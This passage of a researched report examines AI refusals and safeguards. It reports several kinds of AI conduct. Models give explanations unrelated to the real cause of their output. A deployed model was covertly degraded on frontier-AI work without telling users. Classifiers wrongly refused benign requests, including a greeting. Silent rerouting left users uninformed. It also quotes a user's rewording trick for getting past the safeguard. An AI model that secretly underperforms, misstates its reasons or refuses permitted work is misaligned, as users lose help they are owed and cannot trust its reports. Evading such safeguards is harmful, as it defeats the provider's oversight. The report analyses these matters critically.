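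This explanation is plausible, but it was probably a guess if a separate filter stopped the question. The blogger had also told the chatbot that the refusal was a mistake, partly to make it more agreeable, so its agreement is weak evidence that he was right.

Asking is even less use after a fallback, because the question goes to the substitute model, which refused nothing.

A model that wrote the refusal itself might be a better source, and several experiments in 2026 are relevant to this. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent them the same requests in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending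 on the wording, and disputed refusals are likely to involve requests of this kind. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings were not much help, since it gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. Even a correct prediction does not show that a model knows the reason for its behavior.

Models are worse at stating the rules they follow. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their policy on each of 45 kinds of harm, then tested them on harmful and harmless prompts. The share of testable responses that matched the model's stated rule was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B. The 13 kinds of harm for which o4-mini gave no usable description did not count against it.

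A chatbot's statement that it "never" helps with a subject is poor evidence that such a rule exists. Most mismatches in Mittal's test came from models that claimed to always refuse something and then did it. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, claimed an absolute rule against religious proselytising but complied with every such prompt. The exact scores deserve some caution, because these models are no longer new and DeepSeek-V3.1 judged many of the answers, including its own.

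Research on the internal workings of models suggests one way a refusal's stated reason can fail to match its actual cause. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, studied six small open models, three of which they had trained further to refuse. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model could not know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asked for something it should not give, such as a real person's private number. The other two were harmless versions of these.

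A model processes text in layers, and each layer's activity is a list of numbers. For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the activity on each harmless prompt from the activity on its refused counterpart, then averaged the differences. This gave one direction for "I can't know" and another for "I shouldn't say". The two directions were similar, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across the models (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They were most alike in the early and middle layers, and the features that distinguished the two kinds of refusal became prominent only near the last layer. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

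A reason that forms late can still be the right one. But in an example that Son and colleagues published, artificially strengthening the late "I can't know" feature made the model cite missing information more, and strengthening the other late feature made it cite safety more. The study covered only six small models and clear-cut prompts that all of them handled as intended, so borderline refusals in a large commercial model might work differently.

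The ideal test of a model's explanation would compare it with a cause that the researchers already know. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, though on omissions instead of refusals. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a thought into the model's written reasoning: avoid Einstein, because he is human and "I hate humans". The models usually left him out. When the researchers asked why, the models' explanations included the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and otherwise tended to give more respectable reasons, such as a wish to include different fields. When the inserted reason was milder, one model's explanations included it in 71% of cases, and the others' in 35% and 14%. These rates don't carry over to refusals, because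 people rarely plant thoughts in a chatbot's reasoning, but they show that a model can give a sensible explanation that has nothing to do with the actual cause.

Training can make a model's explanations of its refusals somewhat more accurate. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions such as whether it would still refuse if it had not been told that the user was a kindergarten teacher. They got the correct answers by removing that detail and running the request again. These answers were based on the model's original behaviour, which shifted a little during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations of refusals matched the new behaviour 63% of the time. That is encouraging, because the model was never trained on the new behaviour, but it is well short of what a user would need to rely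 on an explanation.

### What a provider can find out later

The method Guo and colleagues used to get their correct answers would also help a provider investigate a complaint. Staff can rerun the request without the attached report, the stored memory or one suspicious phrase and see whether the block disappears, rather than asking the model why it refused. This works on classifiers as well as models. It shows what triggered the block, but not whether the block was right.

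Recognising a mistaken refusal usually takes a person who can compare the request with the written rule. A classifier has to act while the user waits, but a reviewer can take longer and ask for facts that weren't in the message, such as proof that a company hired the penetration tester. The provider must still have the request, though. Forrester notes that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which gives reviewers at least that long. If OpenAI doesn't retain an organisation's data, there may be nothing to review when that organisation complains. Reviewers also see only the blocks that someone reports or the provider selects for checking.

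Once a provider has corrected a classifier, it can replay old requests to see which ones now get through. The results are harder to interpret if the rules changed too, as they did in Anthropic's August biology update. If a question passed after that update, the earlier block might have been a false positive, or it might have been correct under a rule that no longer applied. To tell which, a reviewer would have to judge the question by the rules in force on the day of the block.

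A malfunction is different because the evidence is in the state of the software, so a provider can confirm it without deciding whether the blocked question was harmful. Logs can show which settings and which version of the classifier were in use, and whether the check ran at all. They can prove, for example, that an app loaded the wrong settings. Automatically comparing the settings in use with the intended ones could catch the fault as it happens, so this is the only kind of mistake that a provider could sometimes announce in the refusal itself.

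## What happens when a bug looks like a policy?

When a provider doesn't announce a fault, users come up with their own explanations. In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". When asked who he was, it began an answer, then deleted the text and showed the error "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* adds that including the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, as did the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

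Many users suspected that somebody had asked OpenAI to remove the name. They most often suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir of the banking family. Futurism mentions two other theories: a request under the EU's "right to be forgotten", and a block aimed at a Chechen member of ISIS who had used the name as an alias. Another David Mayer, a British theatre historian who had died the year before, had once been mistaken for a terrorist, so IFLScience thought he might have made such a request.

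Users found that ChatGPT would talk freely about "David de Rothschild". This counts against the most popular theory, that he had asked to be removed, because he would be unlikely to leave out the name he is best known by. De Rothschild denied making any request and blamed "conspiracy theories", ZME Science reports. Zittrain also denied making one. Both professors' work was cited in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but when reporters tried other authors cited there, the chatbot wrote their names without trouble, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

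OpenAI at first said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. The statement was general, but as a reply to questions about Mayer it made a removal request seem likely. On Tuesday 3 December, a week after the question first appeared on Reddit, the company told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". By then ChatGPT could write the name again.

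The users were wrong about Mayer, but OpenAI did have a tool that kept certain names out of answers for privacy reasons, and the other names still stopped the chatbot after the repair, according to the Deccan Herald. OpenAI did not explain why Mayer's name had been blocked. The tool may have misclassified it, which would make this a false positive, or a fault may have put it on the wrong list.

### The wrong model in the logs

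OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. On 12 February, a subscriber who had been using it since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. Users saw no error message, but the subscriber switched on detailed logs and found that the model answering was `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The resulting thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, is titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

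One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* concluded that the company was taking access back from subscribers through "false triggers about cybersecurity". The user also suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different models on people. Both explanations fitted what users could see, because a secret test and a security check would each leave another model's name in the log.

OpenAI intended some of the rerouting. It had launched the model with classifiers meant to detect suspicious cyber activity, and had warned that these might affect legitimate developers while it calibrated them. In a statement that a user copied into the forum thread, OpenAI said that people who had lost access could get it back by verifying their identity. It also said that it planned to add notices to its Codex products, so the rerouting had started before there was any notice to explain it.

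But there was also a bug. One user who followed the affair wrote that it had wrongly flagged people for cyber abuse, that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it, and that most of those people didn't need to do anything to keep using the model. Reroutes caused by the rule and by the bug left the same model name in the logs, so the logs could not be used to tell them apart. Only OpenAI could count how many came from each, by comparing the flags with its intended settings.

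Users deciding whether to verify their identity needed to know whether the rule or the bug had affected them. A security researcher affected by the rule would benefit from sending OpenAI proof of identity, while a programmer affected by the bug only needed to wait. The advice in the forum statement was the same for both.

The confusion has no clear end date. Someone in the Hacker News thread suggested that an OpenAI employee's post on X might explain the change. That post was dated 11 February, so a possible explanation was already public when the subscriber began searching the logs the next day. A later comment reports that the rerouting had returned for a user who had already verified through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. If verification worked as the statement described, this was probably another error, but nobody could have confirmed that from the log either.

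### "hello!"

Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, filed a bug report on 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out. Nearly every session he opened in Claude Code was switching to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes his report and complaints from other users. One could not get help with a CV for an application security architect job. An immunologist wrote that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

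*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code review software, describes a classifier that seemed broken because it blocked a greeting. Famulare looked at what else Claude Code was sending, found the same thing in six sessions in a row, and concluded that the classifier was reacting to the standard text that accompanies every request. This text included the names of his connected data sources, such as `IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections`.

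If Famulare was right, the classifier was triggered by a page of material about disease that ended with "hello!", not by the greeting itself. Anthropic was blocking nearly all biology at the time, so the block was less strange than it looked, although Anthropic surely had not meant to block greetings. The most useful thing Famulare could do was disconnect the data source, but few people would think of that after a one-word message was blocked.

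On launch day, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first. On the evening of 10 June, a spokesperson told Claburn's paper, The Register, that the safeguards had been too stringent and that Anthropic was working to reduce false positives in biology. The spokesperson's statement fits Famulare's diagnosis but does not confirm it. The general explanation took about a day, and the retrained biology classifier came two months later, in August.

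Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions didn't indicate how often he would be blocked, because each new session sends the same data sources. Someone who had read the figure might reasonably have taken a second or third block in a row as evidence of a malfunction.

### Discord bans people for chessboards

Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, had a similar mix of misjudgment and malfunction. In early July 2026, people reported that Discord had banned them for posting harmless pictures such as chessboards, spreadsheets and Minecraft inventory grids. According to Windows Central, one user claimed to have found a vulnerability in the platform's AI moderation that made it mistake any square grid for malicious content and permanently ban whoever posted it.

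After about a week of such reports, Discord explained that it compares images with known harmful material and that this matching can produce false positives. It said an employee therefore always reviews flagged content before the company acts on it. The matching had misfired on grids, and Discord had planned for that kind of mistake. But it hadn't planned for a bug in the next step, which turned temporary upload limits into account bans, according to the AI Incident Database. The bug also stopped the system from automatically restoring accounts that Discord had cleared, so a reviewer's correct decision might have no effect.

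GMX reports that Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologised for about 200 wrongful bans over grid-like images during one weekend and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images. Discord reversed them all. The theory that grid-like images triggered the bans explained only about 2% of them. Users noticed the grid bans because they came in a cluster and looked absurd, while the others had built up over as long as two months.

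### Two opposite mistakes

In the Mayer case, users assumed that what OpenAI later called a mistake was deliberate. That assumption can harm people outside the dispute, as de Rothschild found when strangers decided that he had censored a chatbot. It also makes the provider's later correction less believable. Someone who already thinks OpenAI is hiding a removal request will probably think "glitch" is a cover story, especially if the company first talked about privacy.

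Users can also mistake a deliberate rule for a fault and keep retrying. People who filed Fable 5's early biology blocks as bugs risked this, since resending would not have changed the rule. Anthropic says it bills for biology refusals "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". A confused user who sends ten versions of a blocked question behaves much like an attacker looking for a version that works, and pays for each attempt. On OpenAI's services, repeated attempts might also trigger extra safety checks.

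Sometimes users suspect either a bug or a policy change and can't tell which it is. In March 2026, Codex began rejecting certain models for some people with ChatGPT accounts, showing an error that the models were "not supported". A forum user collected more than 20 such cases under the title *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded for free tier users?* One person's usage allowance had reset without restoring access, which ruled out an exhausted quota. OpenAI's website still advertised GPT-5.3 on the free plan, which suggested a fault, but OpenAI might have withdrawn the model and not yet updated the site. Users therefore couldn't tell whether to wait for a fix or pay for a better plan.

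### Would a status page have helped?

Companies already use status pages to report outages, and a good entry can answer most of a user's questions. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026), which offers OpenAI's models in its coding tools, reported that the provider of GPT-5.3 Codex was returning intermittent errors. It was automatically rerouting traffic and advised users to pick another model in the meantime. Anyone who got an unexpected model that afternoon could learn from the entry that the cause was a fault, not a judgment about their work.

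In February, OpenAI could have used a similar entry to tell Codex users that a bug was flagging too many accounts, and that people who did no security work could wait. The entry would have helped security researchers less, because the intended rule applied to them at the same time. It would also have needed more detail than status pages often give. For example, OpenAI's *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026) reported a mitigation in April and a full recovery two hours later, but no cause.

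A detailed entry about a different problem can even mislead users. Around the time of the February rerouting, OpenAI reported that an update had accidentally removed a configuration some servers needed to route requests, causing some Codex operations to fail. A subscriber who had just found GPT-5.2 in the logs could easily have mistaken this for the explanation, since it also involved Codex and routing and happened the same week. But the subscriber's requests were succeeding on the wrong model, not failing.

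Mistaken refusals are also unlikely to show up in the figures that prompt a company to post a status page entry. OpenAI's status page reports availability as an aggregate across all customers, models and error types. A fault on the scale of Discord's 8,200 bans, which affected roughly 0.004% of its monthly users, would barely change that figure. Anthropic might have had nothing to post about Famulare's greeting, because by its account the safeguards were strict rather than broken.

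An incident code in the response would link a known fault to a particular request. GitHub, for instance, could have marked each rerouted answer with the outage's incident number. This works only if the fault has been detected before the response is sent. During the Codex bug, a code would presumably have given cyber risk as the reason, because that was the faulty check's result, and the mistake would have looked more official to users.

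But a provider can correct that afterwards. The subscriber's log contained the model's name and a unique ID for the response. If OpenAI kept a record of which IDs the bug had affected, it could tell those users that the flag was wrong, that they did not need to verify, and that GPT-5.2 had done part of their work. That last fact would help them decide whether to recheck a day's code. Users can't learn from a public statement whether their own requests were affected.

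In the Mayer case, one public correction was enough because the block was the same for everyone. OpenAI might also have had good reason not to discuss the names that remained blocked, since confirming that someone had asked for privacy could draw attention to that person.

Users also have to believe the correction. In another incident, an in-game announcement from Marvel Rivals set off Discord's child safety filters and led to a wave of false bans. Discord emailed the people affected a gift link for three months of its paid service, and some suspected a scam, according to Tech Issues Today. An employee had to confirm on Reddit that the emails were real. A notice inside the restored account would have been easier to trust.

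## What happened when Anthropic hid a restriction from users?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made some answers worse when users were working on developing advanced AI models. The restriction was a deliberate policy, not a bug or a classifier error, and Anthropic had also chosen to hide from users when it applied. AI researchers objected within hours, and late on Wednesday evening the company announced that it would make the safeguard visible.

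### What the safeguard did

Anthropic described the safeguard on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page report on its testing and safety measures. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced large language models). Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare text and feed it to a new model), the infrastructure that spreads training over many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning.

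Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic weakened it first. The company listed three methods it might use:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that a provider adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of extra or existing weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A provider can then use the altered version for some requests only.

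For example, an engineer training a model on 500 chips might have received code that ran correctly but left out the best way to speed it up.

Early prototypes did more obvious damage. Anthropic reports that they caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model. It found no increase in signs of distress with the version it launched.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share could be much higher for those organisations. If they accounted for all the affected traffic and used Claude about as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their traffic (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers probably use Claude more than average, which would lower that share.

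Fable 5's other new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and they worked quite differently:

| At launch | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where Anthropic announced it | Launch post and system card | System card only |
| What answered a flagged request | Opus 4.8 | A weakened Fable 5 |
| What the user saw | A notice every time | Nothing |
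| Anthropic's estimate of its reach | Under 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic |

In its launch post, Anthropic listed the areas its classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8. The promise was accurate for the listed areas, but someone who read only that post would reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden restrictions.

A visible fallback also lets users estimate how much help they have lost, because they can look up the substitute's performance. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, Anthropic measured 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Someone unknowingly using the weakened Fable 5 would have assumed that the 80% figure applied.

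### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had to justify both restricting this work and hiding the restriction. In the system card, it justified the restriction mainly on safety grounds. It was concerned about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build models as risky as its own with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe these risks were. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic wanted a technical barrier as well, because the terms alone would not stop the companies most willing to break them.

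After the backlash, a spokesperson gave national security as a further reason for the restriction. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the argument was that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up, for instance by optimising their own chips. This reason fits the system card's chip design example well, but the original passage did not mention foreign adversaries.

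Anthropic explained the secrecy when it announced the reversal, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, because they learn from each notice that an attempt has failed and can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. A classifier that withstands this has to catch many variations on a forbidden request, so it takes time to get right and also catches more harmless requests. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, so it could release the model sooner and with very few false positives.

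Mowshowitz quotes a user who said, perhaps jokingly, that they could keep Fable 5 helping with research into the internal workings of models by writing "for safety reasons" every six words and never using the word "improve". This user's work may have been harmless, but a company building a competing model could use the same trick.

The argument for secrecy is plausible, but Anthropic weakened it by disclosing that the safeguard existed. A rival that had read the system card could have sent the same task twice, once as work on a major new model and once disguised as coursework, and compared the answers. This would have been slower and less certain than waiting for a notice, so secrecy would still have given some protection. But a well-funded company could run hundreds of these comparisons, which a graduate student probably couldn't afford.

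Anthropic did not hide its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, even though hiding a safeguard may make it harder to evade and misuse in those areas could do more immediate harm. Most likely, it had less need to. It was extending classifiers it had already run on earlier models, but was still developing a robust one for AI development.

### Why researchers objected

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI", and said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. "Misaligned" usually describes a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Fable 5 was doing what Anthropic wanted, so the word fits only from the user's point of view.

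That point of view matters, though, because the user can't see who caused the problem. In the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Mowshowitz noticed the tension between worrying about this and deliberately weakening the model's help with such research. Giving less help is milder than sabotage, but an engineer at a rival company who received poor code couldn't have known which had happened.

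Hidden degradation could also spoil an experiment. A researcher might ask Fable 5 to write code for two training methods to compare them. If the safeguard weakens the code for only one method, that method may lose even if it is better, and the researcher may publish the wrong conclusion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried about the effects on academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research.

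Benchmarking was already hard when fallbacks were visible. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name. Vals AI could still score Fable 5 both with and without the answers that came from Opus 4.8. It could not have done this with hidden degradation, because it would not have known which answers to exclude.

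Users who know about a restriction can also work around it by using another company's model or doing that part of the job by hand. Without knowing, they would have had no reason to switch and would have kept paying for Fable 5, which cost twice as much as the current Opus models.

The secrecy could affect far more people than the safeguard itself, because users might now suspect that any disappointing answer about machine learning was made worse on purpose. According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 would secretly make its answers worse, and said it was "already seeing" the model filter its work on running AI models efficiently. Any notices the firm saw would have come from one of the visible safeguards, but if it saw only poor answers, it could not have known that a safeguard was responsible.

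Using rough numbers, Mowshowitz argued that a hidden safeguard affecting 0.03% of requests does more harm than openly moving 0.3% of requests to a weaker model. He assumed that people would worry about the hidden safeguard in 3% of requests and at 10% or even half of all organisations. The figures for worry are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on them much, because a visible safeguard can leave everyone it doesn't affect confident that their answers are genuine.

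Other critics focused on who would benefit from the restriction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, so the technology would still advance and power would become more concentrated. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect took the message to be "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

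Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research and imagined Fable 5 telling someone working on Alzheimer's disease that it was becoming "a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". Anthropic had aimed the safeguard at frontier model development, so it should not have affected most medical projects. But a researcher whose project involved training a large model could not have checked whether the classifier had classified it correctly.

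These critics mostly objected to what the policy made possible. They didn't point to a particular experiment it had ruined, which is unsurprising because the safeguard was new and Anthropic had designed it to go unnoticed.

### What could be said in its defence

Mowshowitz thought that hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake, but he also defended the thinking behind it. Judged only by the answers people received, the hidden version was probably the least harmful way to enforce the restriction. It would have interfered with fewer requests than a visible classifier, and the affected users would still have received an answer from Fable 5. He thought Anthropic was trying to limit the number of people affected and failed to see how many would lose trust.

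He also pointed out that every AI company limits its models in ways users cannot see. Training makes models avoid sexual or violent material, for example, and even the companies don't fully know what else it suppresses. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a model to have no hidden limits. But a weakness that comes from training is usually part of the model everyone uses, so independent tests can reveal it. Anthropic's safeguard weakened Fable 5 only when it detected certain work, so the model could do well on a public test but worse on a researcher's actual project.

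Anthropic could also argue that it had disclosed the policy in the system card, which anyone could read. That disclosure made the public argument possible and was better than degrading answers with no announcement. But researchers could learn from it only that some answers would be worse, and they needed to know which ones.

### The reversal

On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Requests flagged as frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers using the API would receive a reason with each refusal, although those who had Anthropic switch models automatically would not get one for a few more days. Mowshowitz gave the quick reversal an A+ but the explanation a B-, because he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for how the mistake had happened.

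Anthropic promised that users would see the fallback every time, but it could guarantee that only in its own products. In July, for example, Cursor was still labelling some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a list of revisions. It kept an account of the hidden version in the section on the model's welfare, but removed the original description of the safeguard and the 0.03% estimate. It gave no new estimate for the visible version, so outsiders can't tell from the card how many more requests that version would catch.

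Anthropic warned that keeping a visible safeguard robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifier. Some people were therefore worse off in one respect. For example, a student training a small model might have escaped the narrow hidden safeguard but been caught by the broader visible one. But the student would know the safeguard had caught the request, and could reword it or decide that Opus 4.8 was good enough.

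Users can also report a mistake if they can see it, and the announcement included instructions for doing so. Mistakes by the biology safeguard were already easy to spot because it was visible. On Wednesday, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the safeguard moved him to Opus 4.8. By the time he published his article, the same question got a normal answer, though it's not clear that his complaint, or anyone else's, caused the change. If the safeguard had secretly degraded the answer instead, he might have received a slightly worse explanation of protein and not known there was a mistake to report.

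The visible version had little time to prove itself, because the export controls of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 until July.

### Should Anthropic restrict AI research at all?

After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, commentators still disagreed about whether the company should limit this kind of work at all. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new notices but thought it would be much better to drop the restriction entirely. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, whether for safety, competition or both.

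The safety argument depends partly on how much the model could speed up a rival. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz saw some tension between this assessment and treating help for rivals as a safety threat. Both can be right, because a model could give a rival a useful boost without doubling its speed. But the safety case for withholding that help from everyone gets weaker as the boost gets smaller.

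The restriction also matched Anthropic's stated concern only loosely. The company was worried about developers who lacked good safeguards, but it described the classifier's targets by type of work, and careful and reckless laboratories would ask for much the same help with training infrastructure. Anthropic planned to address this problem in cybersecurity and biology through verified access, and its launch post announced programmes for both fields but not for AI development.

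Howard suggested instead that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may use it that way. This would remove the suspicion that Anthropic was protecting its lead, and he thought it would stop the frontier from advancing. However, it would give less careful developers the help that Anthropic wanted to keep from them, and they might then advance the frontier themselves.

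The critics' suspicion about commercial motives is hard to prove or dismiss. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month, and hampering competitors would benefit it financially. But a company that sincerely feared a race to build more powerful AI might adopt the same restriction, so the restriction is weak evidence of either motive. The secrecy made the commercial explanation seem more likely to critics such as Lambert, who had asked why AI research did not get a visible classifier as the other areas did. When Anthropic introduced one, he wrote that it addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

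## Does knowing the cause help the person refused?

Lambert and the other critics of Fable 5's hidden safeguard assumed that people are better off knowing when a system holds back, and why. That is plausible, but it combines several claims that could turn out differently. Someone who learns the true cause of a refusal might:

- choose a better next step, such as waiting for a repair instead of applying for verified access
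- trust the system more accurately, relying on it where it works and checking it where it doesn't
- feel fairly treated, even if the refusal stands
- report real errors and leave correct blocks alone

Researchers could test all four by telling some refused users the true cause, telling others nothing, and comparing what the two groups do next. Most have instead shown people differently worded refusals and asked how they feel about them, which is easier.

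### How people react to refusals

The largest set of reactions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, get answers from two chatbots, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, labelling 3,500 answers by hand and training a classifier on them to find two kinds of refusal in the rest. "Ethical" refusals are made on grounds of safety, law or propriety, and "technical" refusals are due to a limitation, such as having no access to current prices.

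Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against an ordinary answer to the same question, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time. After Pasch adjusted for which models were compared, the type of competing answer and the length of both answers, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

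The figures don't show whether people would mind "I won't" more than "I can't" as the reason for the same refusal, because the two kinds of refusal answered different questions. Someone who asks for today's gold price may half expect to hear that the chatbot has no live data, while someone who asks for an edgy joke expects a joke. The classifier also used both the question and the reply, so it could label a refusal ethical even if the reply gave no reason. One of Pasch's examples is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in response to a question about hacking.

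People were a little more forgiving when a refusal had an obvious justification. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 30% of the questions that received ethical refusals as sensitive. Refusals of those questions won 11% of comparisons, against 7% for the other ethical refusals. Longer ethical refusals also did better, perhaps because they more often included a reason or an alternative, but Pasch measured their length, not their content.

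Experiments can separate the effect of a refusal's wording from the effect of the question refused. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports one study of refusals due to technical limits and another of refusals due to policy. Each study varied only the style of refusal, comparing a brief denial that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting styles. The brief denial frustrated people most, and they found it less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

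Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the US to rate eight exchanges each. The participants played roles. For example, a question about preventing network intrusions might come from an IT specialist protecting a company or from a hacker looking for defences to get round. The chatbot either answered in full or held back in one of four ways. These are the average ratings out of 7, calculated from the researchers' regression results:

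| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Transparency | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Deliberately vague answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

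Adding a reason to a flat refusal raised the transparency rating by about 1.5 points but satisfaction by only 0.8. People evidently noticed the reason, but most of their disappointment remained.

The ratings for the vague answer are more troubling. In this strategy, which Zheng and colleagues call "partial compliance", the chatbot sounds cooperative but leaves out specifics and doesn't say it is holding back. It was the least open of the four strategies, yet people, who couldn't see what was missing, rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason. A provider that trained its model to maximise such ratings might end up with something close to hidden degradation. Current training seems to discourage vague answers, since the automated scoring models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked them last.

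Zheng and colleagues varied the chatbot's strategy, not the cause of the refusal. No actual policy or filter error was behind the refusals. GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance, including a reason for refusing to answer "How do vaccines work?" Participants rated how a reason sounded and could not check whether it was true.

### Reasons matter less when refusals are frequent

People who use chatbots for sensitive work may be refused many times a week. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving reasons still helps when refusals are repeated. They showed 599 people a series of 18 questions with AI responses, of which none, two or four were refusals. In half of the groups with refusals, the chatbot wrote only that it was unable to answer. In the others, it added that it had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

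With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Opinions of the system as a whole were about the same in every group, with or without reasons.

These refusals were due to missing knowledge, which is closer to inability than to policy, so people might respond differently to a safety block. But if the pattern holds, giving reasons will raise satisfaction least among the people who are refused most. Famulare, whose sessions with Fable 5 kept switching models at the first message, would be one of them. A reason might still have been very useful to him, even if he stayed annoyed, because he could have disconnected the data source without investigating.

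Satisfaction is a poor guide to usefulness for another reason. Half of the answers that Nahar and colleagues showed people were false. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. If people prefer a doubtful answer to none, a provider can't judge from satisfaction ratings alone whether a notice helped them.

### Trust and fairness

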